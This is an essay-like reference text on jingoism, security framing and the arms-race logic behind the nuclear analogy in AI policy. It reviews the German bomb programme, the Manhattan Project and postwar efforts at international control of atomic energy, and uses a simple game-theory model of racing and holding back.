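# Jingoism and the nuclear analogy in AI policy

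## What jingoism, security framing and an arms race are

The nuclear analogy in AI policy means reasoning about artificial intelligence from the history, strategy or regulation of nuclear weapons. In 2024, for example, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The new programme would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites the recommendation as one sign that the nuclear analogy has prevailed over the fifty or more others that analysts have used for AI.

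People who want to restrain AI also use the analogy. Gibbons notes that some look to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for lessons or propose an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kluth (2026), in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recommends Cold War thinking for understanding the AI threat. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on the nuclear record and found that nuclear models dominate proposals about global catastrophic risk and international security. The historian Adam Tooze argues in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026) ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project") that the comparison creates urgency and drama but also reassures people, and so gives them a sanitised picture of the danger.

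A call to race is based on a judgement about the rival, usually also on a view of how a government should handle the matter, and sometimes on a liking for the contest itself. People often argue about one of these while believing they are arguing about another.

### Jingoism and the assessment of threats

Jingoism is belligerent nationalism that treats a contest with a foreign rival as good or necessary in itself. The name comes from a music-hall song by G. W. Hunt that the singer G. H. MacDermott made popular in 1878, when Russia was at war with the Ottoman Empire and the British were debating whether to intervene. Its chorus began "We don't want to fight, but by Jingo if we do" and went on to boast of Britain's ships, men and money. "By Jingo" is an old English oath, a polite substitute for "by Jesus".

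The chorus that gave jingoism its name begins "We don't want to fight". Few people would call their own view jingoism, so a speaker's stated motives are a poor guide to whether it is. A better test is what would change the speaker's mind. An official who warns that a rival will have a certain weapon within two years is making a threat assessment, which evidence can disprove. If it does, an official who had no other reason for wanting a crash programme would stop asking for one. A jingoist would keep asking, because the rival's progress was never the real reason, and would want to press the advantage if the rival turned out to be behind.

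Alarm about a rival can also be correct, so dismissing every warning as jingoism risks missing a real threat. Jervis (1978) gives the standard example in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany that was content with the existing order, but Jervis writes that it "helped destroy Europe" when applied to Nazi Germany.

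### Security framing

Security framing means presenting an issue as a matter of national survival, which then justifies urgency, secrecy and exceptional measures. Scholars call it securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises the theory as dividing issues into three kinds. A non-political issue is of no concern to government. A politicised issue is part of ordinary public policy, open to debate and subject to the usual procedures. A securitised issue is one that people have come to accept as an urgent threat to existence, which takes it "beyond the established rules of the game".

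In this theory, calling something a security matter is a speech act, an utterance that itself performs an action. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes the three scholars' comparisons, which include making a promise and naming a ship. To securitise an issue, a speaker with enough standing has to argue that one thing threatens the existence of another, and an audience has to agree. Until the audience agrees, the speaker has made only what the theorists call a securitising move. In the Commission's recommendation, the Commission is the speaker, the United States is the thing under threat, China is the source of the threat and Congress is the audience. The exceptional measure is a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

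Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde study how an issue comes to count as a security issue, not whether the threat is real. A speaker can securitise a real danger as easily as an imaginary one, so showing that someone has used security framing does not refute them.

It also does not show that they are jingoists. Environmental campaigners who describe ecological collapse as a threat to human survival use security framing without having a foreign enemy in mind. Jingoism does not require a claim that survival is at stake. MacDermott's audiences could cheer for a war with Russia even though no Russian army was about to land in Britain.

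Security framing reliably changes who gets to check the argument. In a real emergency, acting faster may be worth the loss of debate. But secrecy also shuts out people who might have found an error in the original assessment, so an error is likely to last longer once a government has securitised the issue.

### Arms races and the security dilemma

An arms race is a build-up in which each side adds weapons in response to what it thinks the other has or plans. James Lewis, writing for the policy institute CEPA, says the idea became prominent in the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European competitors built warships against one another. It came back with German rearmament in the 1930s and again with nuclear weapons in the 1950s. In all these cases, observers could tell who was ahead by counting battleships or missiles.

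Lewis thinks "arms race" misdescribes AI because AI is a software tool developed mostly by private companies for profit, and there is no agreed measure of who leads. Hatz found a broad consensus among scholars that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, although competition in its military applications could become one. Some works in Hatz's review use the term "technology race" instead. But the choice of term matters less than Lewis suggests, because the mechanism that drives arms races can operate without weapons. It needs only two parties that each have reason to fear what the other could do with a lead.

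The political scientist John Herz named that mechanism the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). When groups live side by side with no authority above them, each must worry that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst in turn. This "vicious circle" can begin even if nobody wants conquest. Herz regarded the position of the two superpowers, newly equipped with atomic bombs, as only the extreme form of a very old dilemma.

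Jervis worked out when the security dilemma is severe and when it is mild. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states rarely have such measures. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes, and any navy of that size could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. When Germany began to build its own fleet before 1914, the British saw it as an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis thought they were right, but that they overlooked that Germany already saw its colonies and trade as hostages to the Royal Navy.

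The risk of an arms race depends partly on whether states can tell each other's defensive weapons from offensive ones, and on whether attack is easier than defence. If defence is easier, a state can make itself safer without making its neighbours much less safe, and it can wait for clear evidence before it reacts. If attack is easier, waiting is dangerous and leaders act on ambiguous signs. What leaders believe about this matters as much as whether they are right. In 1914 the continental powers acted on the belief that whoever moved first would win quickly, although trenches and machine guns in fact favoured defence.

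The dilemma is worst when leaders do not know they are in it. During the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. Jervis quotes the exchange to show how leaders who see their own arms as plainly defensive conclude that a rival who objects to them must be planning aggression. But a frightened rival will object too, and leaders who reason this way cannot tell a frightened rival from an aggressive one.

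The same question now comes up about AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. Analysts told CBS News, for *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, that they feared the two countries' race could take all of humanity "off a cliff".

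### Threat inflation

Threat inflation means describing a rival's capability or intent as greater than the evidence supports. It need not involve lying. Jervis points out that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, and that those who already see a particular state as an enemy react to it faster and more strongly. *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie* (Lindley 2009), a set of classroom notes on the film *Dr. Strangelove*, lists some common misperceptions: people think the enemy more evil than it is, fail to see their own faults, and do not understand how the other side sees them. Lindley adds that the Soviet Union was in some respects worse than its opponents imagined, so people can also think an enemy better than it is.

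According to Lewis, people usually declare an arms race to press for more spending, attack incumbents or call for measures against a perceived risk. The best-known case of threat inflation is the missile gap, the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles.

### A game of racing and holding back

In 1903 the British officer W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He reasoned that Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built one, and Russia a considerable offensive advantage if it alone did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money but would at least be no worse off, so the balance favoured building. Jervis, who reprints the passage, observes that Nicholson never mentioned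 the possibility that neither side would build.

A simple game restores that possibility. Two states each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race for a weapon or hold back. The numbers are illustrative and show how good each outcome is for one state; the other faces the same numbers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 1 |

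Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both. Game theorists call this pattern a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who will eat well if all of them stay to trap the stag, but who get nothing if one of the others runs off after a rabbit. Even here, what a state should do depends on what it expects of the other. Let *p* be the chance that the rival races. Then the average payoffs are:

- holding back: 4(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 4 − 4*p*
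- racing: 3(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 3 − 2*p*

The two are equal when *p* is one half. Below that, holding back pays better, and above it racing does.

Suppose the true chance that the rival races is 0.3. Holding back is then worth 2.8 and racing 2.4, so the state should hold back. But if its intelligence service reports 0.6, holding back seems to be worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so its leaders race, reasoning correctly from a bad estimate. If the rival sees this, it does better to race too, getting 1 instead of 0. Both then end up with 1 when they could have had 4, and whoever supplied the inflated estimate can point to the rival's new programme as proof that the estimate was right.

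A state can also do worse by estimating the chance too low. If the true chance is 0.6 but the state believes it is 0.3, it holds back and gets an expected payoff of 1.6, when racing would have given it 1.8.

People can exaggerate the payoffs as well as the probability. A race narrative claims that a rival is racing and that coming second would be disastrous, so it also concerns the 0 in the table. If that 0 becomes −8, holding back is worth 4 − 12*p*, and the threshold falls from one half to one tenth. A state that correctly estimates the probability at 0.3 will now race. Jervis considers this fear of being left exposed the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A dispute over a weapons programme may therefore be mostly about how bad second place would be, and have little to do with what the rival is doing.

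In all these versions, better information can help. If each side would hold back as long as the other did, inspectors can remove the reason to race by showing each side that the other is holding back.

That stops being true if winning becomes attractive enough. If the payoff for racing alone in the original table rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 5 − 4*p*, against 4 − 4*p* for holding back. Racing is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so even a state certain that its rival would hold back would race. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would each get if both held back. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and no improvement in intelligence about the rival's plans will change the outcome.

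The extra 2 points might represent a real gain, such as territory or the power to dictate terms. They might also represent jingoism, because leaders or voters who value beating the rival for its own sake effectively raise the payoff for racing alone. A better estimate can correct threat inflation like that in the first example, but it cannot remove this desire to win.

An agreement can help if it changes the payoffs. If inspectors catch a racing state with probability *d* and the penalty is *F*, holding back becomes the better choice when *d* × *F* is greater than 1. If they catch half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 2. There is no world government to impose it, so the penalty is often that the other side starts racing too. This can be enough when the same two states face each other repeatedly, because a state that breaks the agreement gains 1 in that round and then loses 3 in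 every later round in which both race. Jervis therefore recommends splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct before it risks much. The method depends on later rounds, so it gives no protection if the first state to win a round can prevent the other from ever responding.

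## The German bomb programme and the Manhattan Project, 1939-1945

In 1939 a few physicists who had fled Hitler feared that he might get a weapon so powerful that no other state could respond. Two German chemists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had split the uranium nucleus in Berlin the winter before, and Germany still had some of the best nuclear physicists in the world. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because of this fear, but Germany never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

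### From secrecy to the Einstein letter

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard at first tried to slow other physicists down. In September 1933 he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one nucleus break up others, which release more neutrons. He kept the idea secret for almost six years, and after the discovery of fission he urged other physicists to stop publishing results that might help Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in May 1939 it applied for a patent on explosives. The application included several sound ideas for the design of a bomb, according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026).

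Hatz cites a study by Katja Grace, who judged Szilard's success limited or ambiguous, though his campaign probably helped prepare the way for wartime censorship. American physicists stopped publishing on fission only after June 1940. That month, two of them reported work from which German scientists learned that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium. Separating plutonium from uranium chemically is far easier than separating uranium-235, the rare form that a uranium bomb needs, from the common uranium-238, but the Germans did almost nothing with the discovery.

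By then Szilard had turned to the government. He and other Hungarian émigrés persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. In it, Einstein asked for regular contact between the government and the physicists, money for research and a secure supply of uranium, and he pointed out that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czech mines it had seized. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes the letter as a call for a Manhattan Project, which is much more than Einstein asked for. The American effort remained small for two years.

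In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, worked out, apparently within days, how a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 could explode. A British committee took up their work, and Roosevelt approved an atomic programme on 9 October 1941. The programme moved from research to production in mid-1942, which is also when American scientists were most afraid of a German bomb, according to Wellerstein's *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015). That June Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about Germany and assumed that the Germans were as capable as his own colleagues. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine but also useful to Compton, who wanted the American programme to go faster.

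The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. In 1944 it took 0.4 per cent of American GDP, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. Its workforce peaked at about 125,000, and about 485,000 people worked on it in total, roughly one American in 250. The plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated uranium-235, cost $1.2 billion and eventually used almost 1 per cent of the country's electricity.

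### What Germany did

The fear of a German bomb had a real basis. Army Ordnance, the German army's weapons office, set up a uranium project in September 1939, two years before Roosevelt approved the American one. According to The New York Review of Books, about a hundred scientists joined, working in groups in several cities. The historian Mark Walker considers German and American results comparable until the summer of 1942.

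Until late 1941 Germany was winning quickly and seemed to need no new weapon. After the Soviet army counterattacked and the United States entered the war, Army Ordnance asked its scientists for the first time when they could deliver nuclear weapons, according to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*. They replied that a bomb was possible in principle but would take enormous resources and could not be built soon. Researchers had already been ordered in December 1941 to stop work that would not produce results in time for the war. Early in 1942 Army Ordnance therefore handed the project to a civilian body, the Reich Research Council, which kept it at laboratory scale.

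German army officials had made the main decision about the bomb months before Compton wrote his memo, though many accounts date the decision later. Belfield writes that Hitler decided against a bomb in June 1942, and the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* treats a meeting that month between the physicist Werner Heisenberg and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, as decisive. But the biographical essay *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* describes the meeting as only confirming an earlier decision, which agrees with Walker's account of the winter review.

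The German scientists also invoked a foreign rival. Once the army lost interest, they risked losing their funding and being sent to the front. *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (Heisenberg and Cassidy, 1995) reproduces the lecture Heisenberg gave to senior officials on 26 February 1942. Walker reports that Heisenberg did not promise a bomb in time for the war, but argued that Germany had to continue its research because the Americans were probably doing the same. The argument won the project further support, including Speer's, though far less than a bomb would have required.

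Popp and colleagues estimate Germany's total nuclear budget at about 10 million marks. They calculate that the 2 billion marks Germany spent on the V-2 rocket burdened its economy about as much as the $2 billion Manhattan Project burdened the American economy. By that measure, the American nuclear effort was about 200 times the size of the German one. They conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, but that a crash programme begun by about mid-1940 might, with a great deal of luck, have produced a few plutonium bombs in 1944.

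Historians disagree about how hard the German scientists tried. Walker distinguishes the state, which never made the industrial effort, from the scientists, who did what they could with the resources they had. Popp and colleagues reject the claim that the scientists did what they could. They found praise for plutonium as an explosive in the introduction and conclusion of the Army's own February 1942 review, but no record of work on it in the technical chapters. No one in Germany had written an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum either. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project (1939 – 1945)*, is more favourable to Heisenberg. In his reading, Heisenberg avoided calculating precisely how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and felt relieved that he never had to choose between building one and refusing.

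Some of the evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German scientists in the summer of 1945 and recorded them with hidden microphones. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), describes how they took the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg first blamed the report on "some dilettante in America". Later that evening he said that in the spring of 1942 he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 men. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed that they had failed because the physicists had not wanted to succeed, "on principle". Hahn said he did not believe that, and Erich Bagge, one of the younger men, called it absurd.

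The recordings are better evidence of what these men knew than of what they had wanted. They were speaking privately, and their confusion about how the bomb worked suggests they had never designed one. But they began to say they had not wanted a bomb only after learning that the Americans had built one, when they needed to explain their own failure.

### What the Allies knew, and when

Some of the evidence about Germany was available in libraries. Popp and colleagues count about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in wartime German journals, many by people a bomb project could hardly have done without. Peierls followed this literature for the British in the first years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote to a security officer about a German paper that seemed to show ignorance of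 a decisive point, but he cautioned that the ignorance might be feigned.

British intelligence had a spy, Paul Rosbaud, in German scientific publishing, and found Heisenberg's movements suspiciously easy to follow. By the end of 1943 it had concluded that the German project was making no real progress, and it told the Americans. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German weapon was unlikely but could not treat that conclusion as final. He wanted someone to account for the German scientists' early interest and for the reports that Germany had enough raw material.

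Wellerstein has some sympathy for Groves, because nobody can prove that a hidden programme does not exist. But Groves had set a standard that no intelligence service could meet during the war. Wellerstein adds that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, since the prospect of a German bomb was bad enough to justify almost anything.

Other officials were already losing their fear. In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was using the past tense, telling some of them that "we had been in a serious race" and citing the German threat to explain why the project had begun. Confirmation came from Alsos, a mission of scientists and intelligence officers that followed the Allied armies into Europe. The mission studied captured documents and laboratories, interviewed scientists and tested river water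 for radioactivity. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in any reasonable time. Wellerstein reports that Groves seems to have remained unsure until the following spring, when the Allies had seized the German materials and scientists.

### Why the work continued

Popp and colleagues say that by 1944 the project had become too large to stop. Its size only partly explains why it continued, though, because much of the growth came after the British had reached their conclusion. At Hanford in Washington State, where the project made its plutonium, the construction camp housed 5,300 workers in November 1943 and 45,000 people by July 1944.

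The purpose of the bomb was also changing. The Allies had wanted it to deter Germany from using one. In June 1943 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they planned to use the bomb against Japan. Japan had no comparable weapon to deter, so the Allies would be building the bomb to drop it.

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined the project solely for deterrence. In his 1985 article, quoted in the blog post *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005), he recalled convincing himself that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using a bomb. He never imagined that the Allies would use theirs, even against the Germans. *Rotblat Account*, a longer extract from the article, describes a dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat,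 writing four decades later, did not vouch for the exact words. If he remembered the meaning correctly, Groves had a second reason to continue the project just two months after he told the British that he could not yet rule out a German bomb.

Late in 1944, when it became clear that Germany had abandoned its project, Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that parts of it were fabricated. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos admitted that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was going, so the official reason was worry about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Wellerstein calls him the only scientist at Los Alamos to leave when Germany ceased to be the target, but notes that other motives may have contributed.

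Rotblat left because the threat that had brought him there was gone. Many of his colleagues had also joined out of fear of Germany, and he later wrote about why they stayed. Most often they told him they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers if they left. But he thought most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

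### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

More organised opposition came from Compton's laboratory in Chicago. According to CERN Courier, the scientists there had solved most of their problems and had time to think about the post-war world. A committee of seven under James Franck, including Szilard, completed *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) on 11 June 1945. They wrote that fear of Germany had been the main motive for building the bomb, and that a nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration".

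Their argument was mostly strategic. Secrecy would not protect the United States for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics. The country could not monopolize the world's uranium, since the Soviet Union was almost certain to have some. A larger stockpile would not make the United States safe either, because an enemy afraid of being outgunned might be tempted to strike first, and American industry and population were concentrated in a few large cities.

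The committee therefore recommended demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, as a first step towards international control. It saw even more reason to wait if the government thought such control impossible, because early use would start an arms race before the United States had built up its lead. Four senior project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, advised on 16 June that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

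Franck and colleagues expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, with considerable help from espionage. Franck's group also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight. Japan surrendered within days of the second, although historians still argue about how much that was due to the bombs and how much to the Soviet declaration of war.

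In July Szilard tried to reach President Truman with a petition. His first version asked for a ban on using the bomb in the current phase of the war and collected 59 signatures in Chicago. He then softened it to win more support, and the final version of 17 July had 70 signatures, including his own. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) stated that Germany's defeat had removed the danger of an atomic attack during the war. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the surrender terms in detail and refused them. Even then, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibility himself.

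Truman never saw Szilard's petition. Belfield says that James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept it from him, but according to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August, while Stimson was abroad, and Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. On 4 July, Groves had written to Churchill's science adviser seeking evidence against Szilard. Project officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and gave the dates when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, an independent researcher who published the petition on his website, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate.

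### Was the race a mistake?

Belfield argues that because Germany was not racing, the Manhattan Project had no German bomb to deter and mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. He suggests that the chances of agreeing on limits might have been much better if the weapons had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. Walker likewise finds it hard to imagine the American effort without credible reports of a German project, or a comparable Soviet effort without Hiroshima. How much later the weapons would otherwise have arrived is guesswork, however. Frisch and Peierls had needed only days to see how a bomb could work, and other physicists would have worked it out too.

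One reader of Belfield's essay objected that he was judging with hindsight. The reader argued that in 1942 nobody could rule out a murderous dictatorship getting the bomb first, and that the American decision was right given that uncertainty. Belfield largely accepts this and calls the scientists "arguably right, ex ante" to support the project.

The German record strengthens this defence. A perfectly informed American spy in 1940 would have reported that the German army had a uranium project, that its physicists knew about plutonium, and that Germany had captured the world's only large plant for making heavy water, in Norway, which it needed for its reactors. Germany did not decide against building a bomb until the winter of 1941-42, and it could have reversed that decision. Few outcomes could have been worse than Hitler alone having the bomb, and when coming second is that bad, even a one-in-ten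 chance that the rival is racing can justify a race.

The Americans did little to check what Germany was doing, which is harder to defend. Compton asked for more intelligence on Germany in the same memo that predicted German bombs in 1943. Groves did not appoint a group to collect it until late that year, although he had broken ground at Oak Ridge and begun buying land at Hanford in February. Early and convincing evidence that Germany had decided not to pursue a bomb on an industrial scale might have saved most of the cost, or at least forced the government to say what else it wanted the bomb for.

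The case for starting the Manhattan Project also does not justify continuing it after Germany's defeat in May 1945, which ended any chance of a German bomb. From then on, the government could justify finishing the weapon only by what it would gain from having it. Stimson and others expected the bomb to shorten the war with Japan, and Groves, by Rotblat's account, wanted it for use against the Soviet Union. Shortening the war was a serious reason, but Einstein had signed his letter and Rotblat had gone to Los Alamos because they feared a German bomb. The change in purpose called for a new decision, and secrecy kept most of those who might have argued against continuing from being heard.

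Stopping at that point would probably not have prevented a nuclear arms race. Soviet spies had already passed much of the project's knowledge to Moscow, and thousands of scientists knew that a bomb was nearly ready. But the Franck committee had asked the government to choose how the world would first learn of the bomb, not to destroy what it had built, and the government could still make that choice in June 1945.

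## The attempt at international control of atomic energy, 1944-1946

A year before the Franck committee, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr asked how the world should learn of the bomb. He wanted the Americans and the British to tell the Soviet Union about their project and open talks on controlling the weapon together. By June 1946 a version of this idea was official American policy. The United States offered at the United Nations to hand its atomic plants to an international authority and eventually give up its bombs, a radical alternative to an arms race.

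### From Bohr's appeal to the Moscow conference

Bohr saw Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about AI and other new technologies, summarises the memorandum he prepared for Roosevelt. In it, Bohr warned of a postwar arms race that he thought only international control could prevent. He said control would require a full exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some "guarantee of common security". He did not explain how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to existing factories and weapons.

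The main strength of Bohr's proposal was its timing. The United States did not yet have a bomb, so Stalin could hardly have taken an offer of talks as a threat. Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, so secrecy was protecting less than Roosevelt and Churchill supposed. But Churchill thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, but Roosevelt, who seldom disagreed with people to their faces, mainly wondered whether Bohr was a security risk.

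Truman avoided telling Stalin clearly about the bomb when they met at Potsdam in July 1945. Stalin began a crash programme to build his own the next month, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

American officials came round to international control slowly and for different reasons. Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and suggested sharing basic science and setting up international inspections. Secretary of War Stimson at first wanted Stalin to liberalise the Soviet Union in exchange for cooperation. He dropped that condition in September 1945, just before he retired, and proposed a direct agreement with Moscow. His memorandum was so unclear that some at the cabinet meeting thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. Secretary of State Byrnes had been more hawkish, but changed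 course when he found that having the bomb did not help him in negotiations. In December 1945 he went to Moscow, where Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

The United States now needed a plan to put before the Commission. Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, whose members included Bush, Conant and General Groves. The committee passed the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, who chaired the group, Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. Lilienthal ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency for regional power and development. After seven weeks the consultants produced what is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

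In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious scheme, in which every country would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. A reactor that generates power can also make plutonium, so a country could lawfully go most of the way to a bomb, and inspectors would have to work out what it intended to do next.

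The consultants doubted that inspectors could do this. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists worked. Americans would probably resent this as much as anyone. Good scientists would not want a job looking for bad faith, and without them the agency would fall behind. Its inspectors might then fail to recognise a plant that worked on an unfamiliar principle.

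Their main objection was political. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme, so a ban enforced only by inspectors would leave the security dilemma in place.

The consultants proposed to take all the dangerous work away from governments. A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, the refineries, the separation plants and the reactors that made plutonium. It would also do all research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do the rest under licence, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine, operating small research reactors and eventually running power stations on fuel leased from the Authority.

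Giving the Authority the sole right to mine uranium would make an inspector's job much easier, because any other mine would be a violation, even if its owners said it was for peaceful purposes. The consultants called this a "red light". The idea depended on the physical fact that every bomb programme had to start with uranium, and on the belief that rich deposits occurred only in special geological conditions.

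The Authority would not have an army able to defend its plants against the host country. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others could seize those on theirs. In the game of racing and holding back, this would raise a state's payoff above zero when it holds back and its rival races. But it would also put bomb material within reach of countries that had none. The American negotiator later estimated that a country might make a bomb within a year of seizing a plant, whereas starting from nothing would take several years.

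Under the plan, the United States would give up its monopoly in stages, and Barnard and colleagues set no date for it to stop making bombs. Acheson's committee calculated that the first disclosures might shorten a capable rival's five-year programme by as much as a year. The consultants accepted this because they did not expect the monopoly to last. They also understood that while all the plants were in the United States, other countries had to trust American intentions or build in secret.

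The weakest part of the plan was a technique called denaturing. The Authority would mix another isotope into the fuel it leased, so that nobody could readily use it in a bomb. The consultants admitted that a country could undo this with a large technical effort. Doubts about the method soon led Groves to assemble a group of Manhattan Project scientists to assess it, according to the Department of State's press release of 9 April 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Zaidi and Dafoe say that denaturing never worked as its supporters hoped. Without it, many of the power stations that the consultants wanted to leave in national hands would have counted as dangerous.

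### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. His speech to the Commission on 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and the argument about unambiguous danger signals. But he left more room for private and national ownership of mines, and made larger changes to the penalties and the timetable.

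According to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, the consultants had left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. He also insisted that none of the Security Council's five permanent members could use its veto to protect a violator. He argued that there would be no time for a long debate, because a country that seized a plant could have its first bomb in perhaps a year.

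Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto was the wrong thing to fight over. So did Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, who pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, even by going to war. This objection is hard to answer, because only a war, or the threat of one, could punish a great power, and abolishing the veto would not make anyone more willing to fight. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto was essential, so it was difficult for him to give way.

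The timetable mattered more. Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working and the penalties were in place. One of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early survey as Baruch's addition, although Acheson's committee had also put raw materials first. Baruch's change was to the end of American bomb production, which the consultants had left unscheduled and he placed after everything the Soviets had to do.

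Wallace objected to this in a letter to Truman in July. He wrote that the Soviets had only "two cards" to bargain with, American ignorance of their scientific progress and American ignorance of their uranium. He argued that Baruch was asking them to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating.

### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a counter-proposal on 19 June. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of information and oversee compliance, and the veto would remain.

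Under this plan the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could reliably tell whether the Soviet Union was building any. Each government had proposed that the other take the first risk. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe that the Soviet government expected the United States to refuse and made the proposal for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

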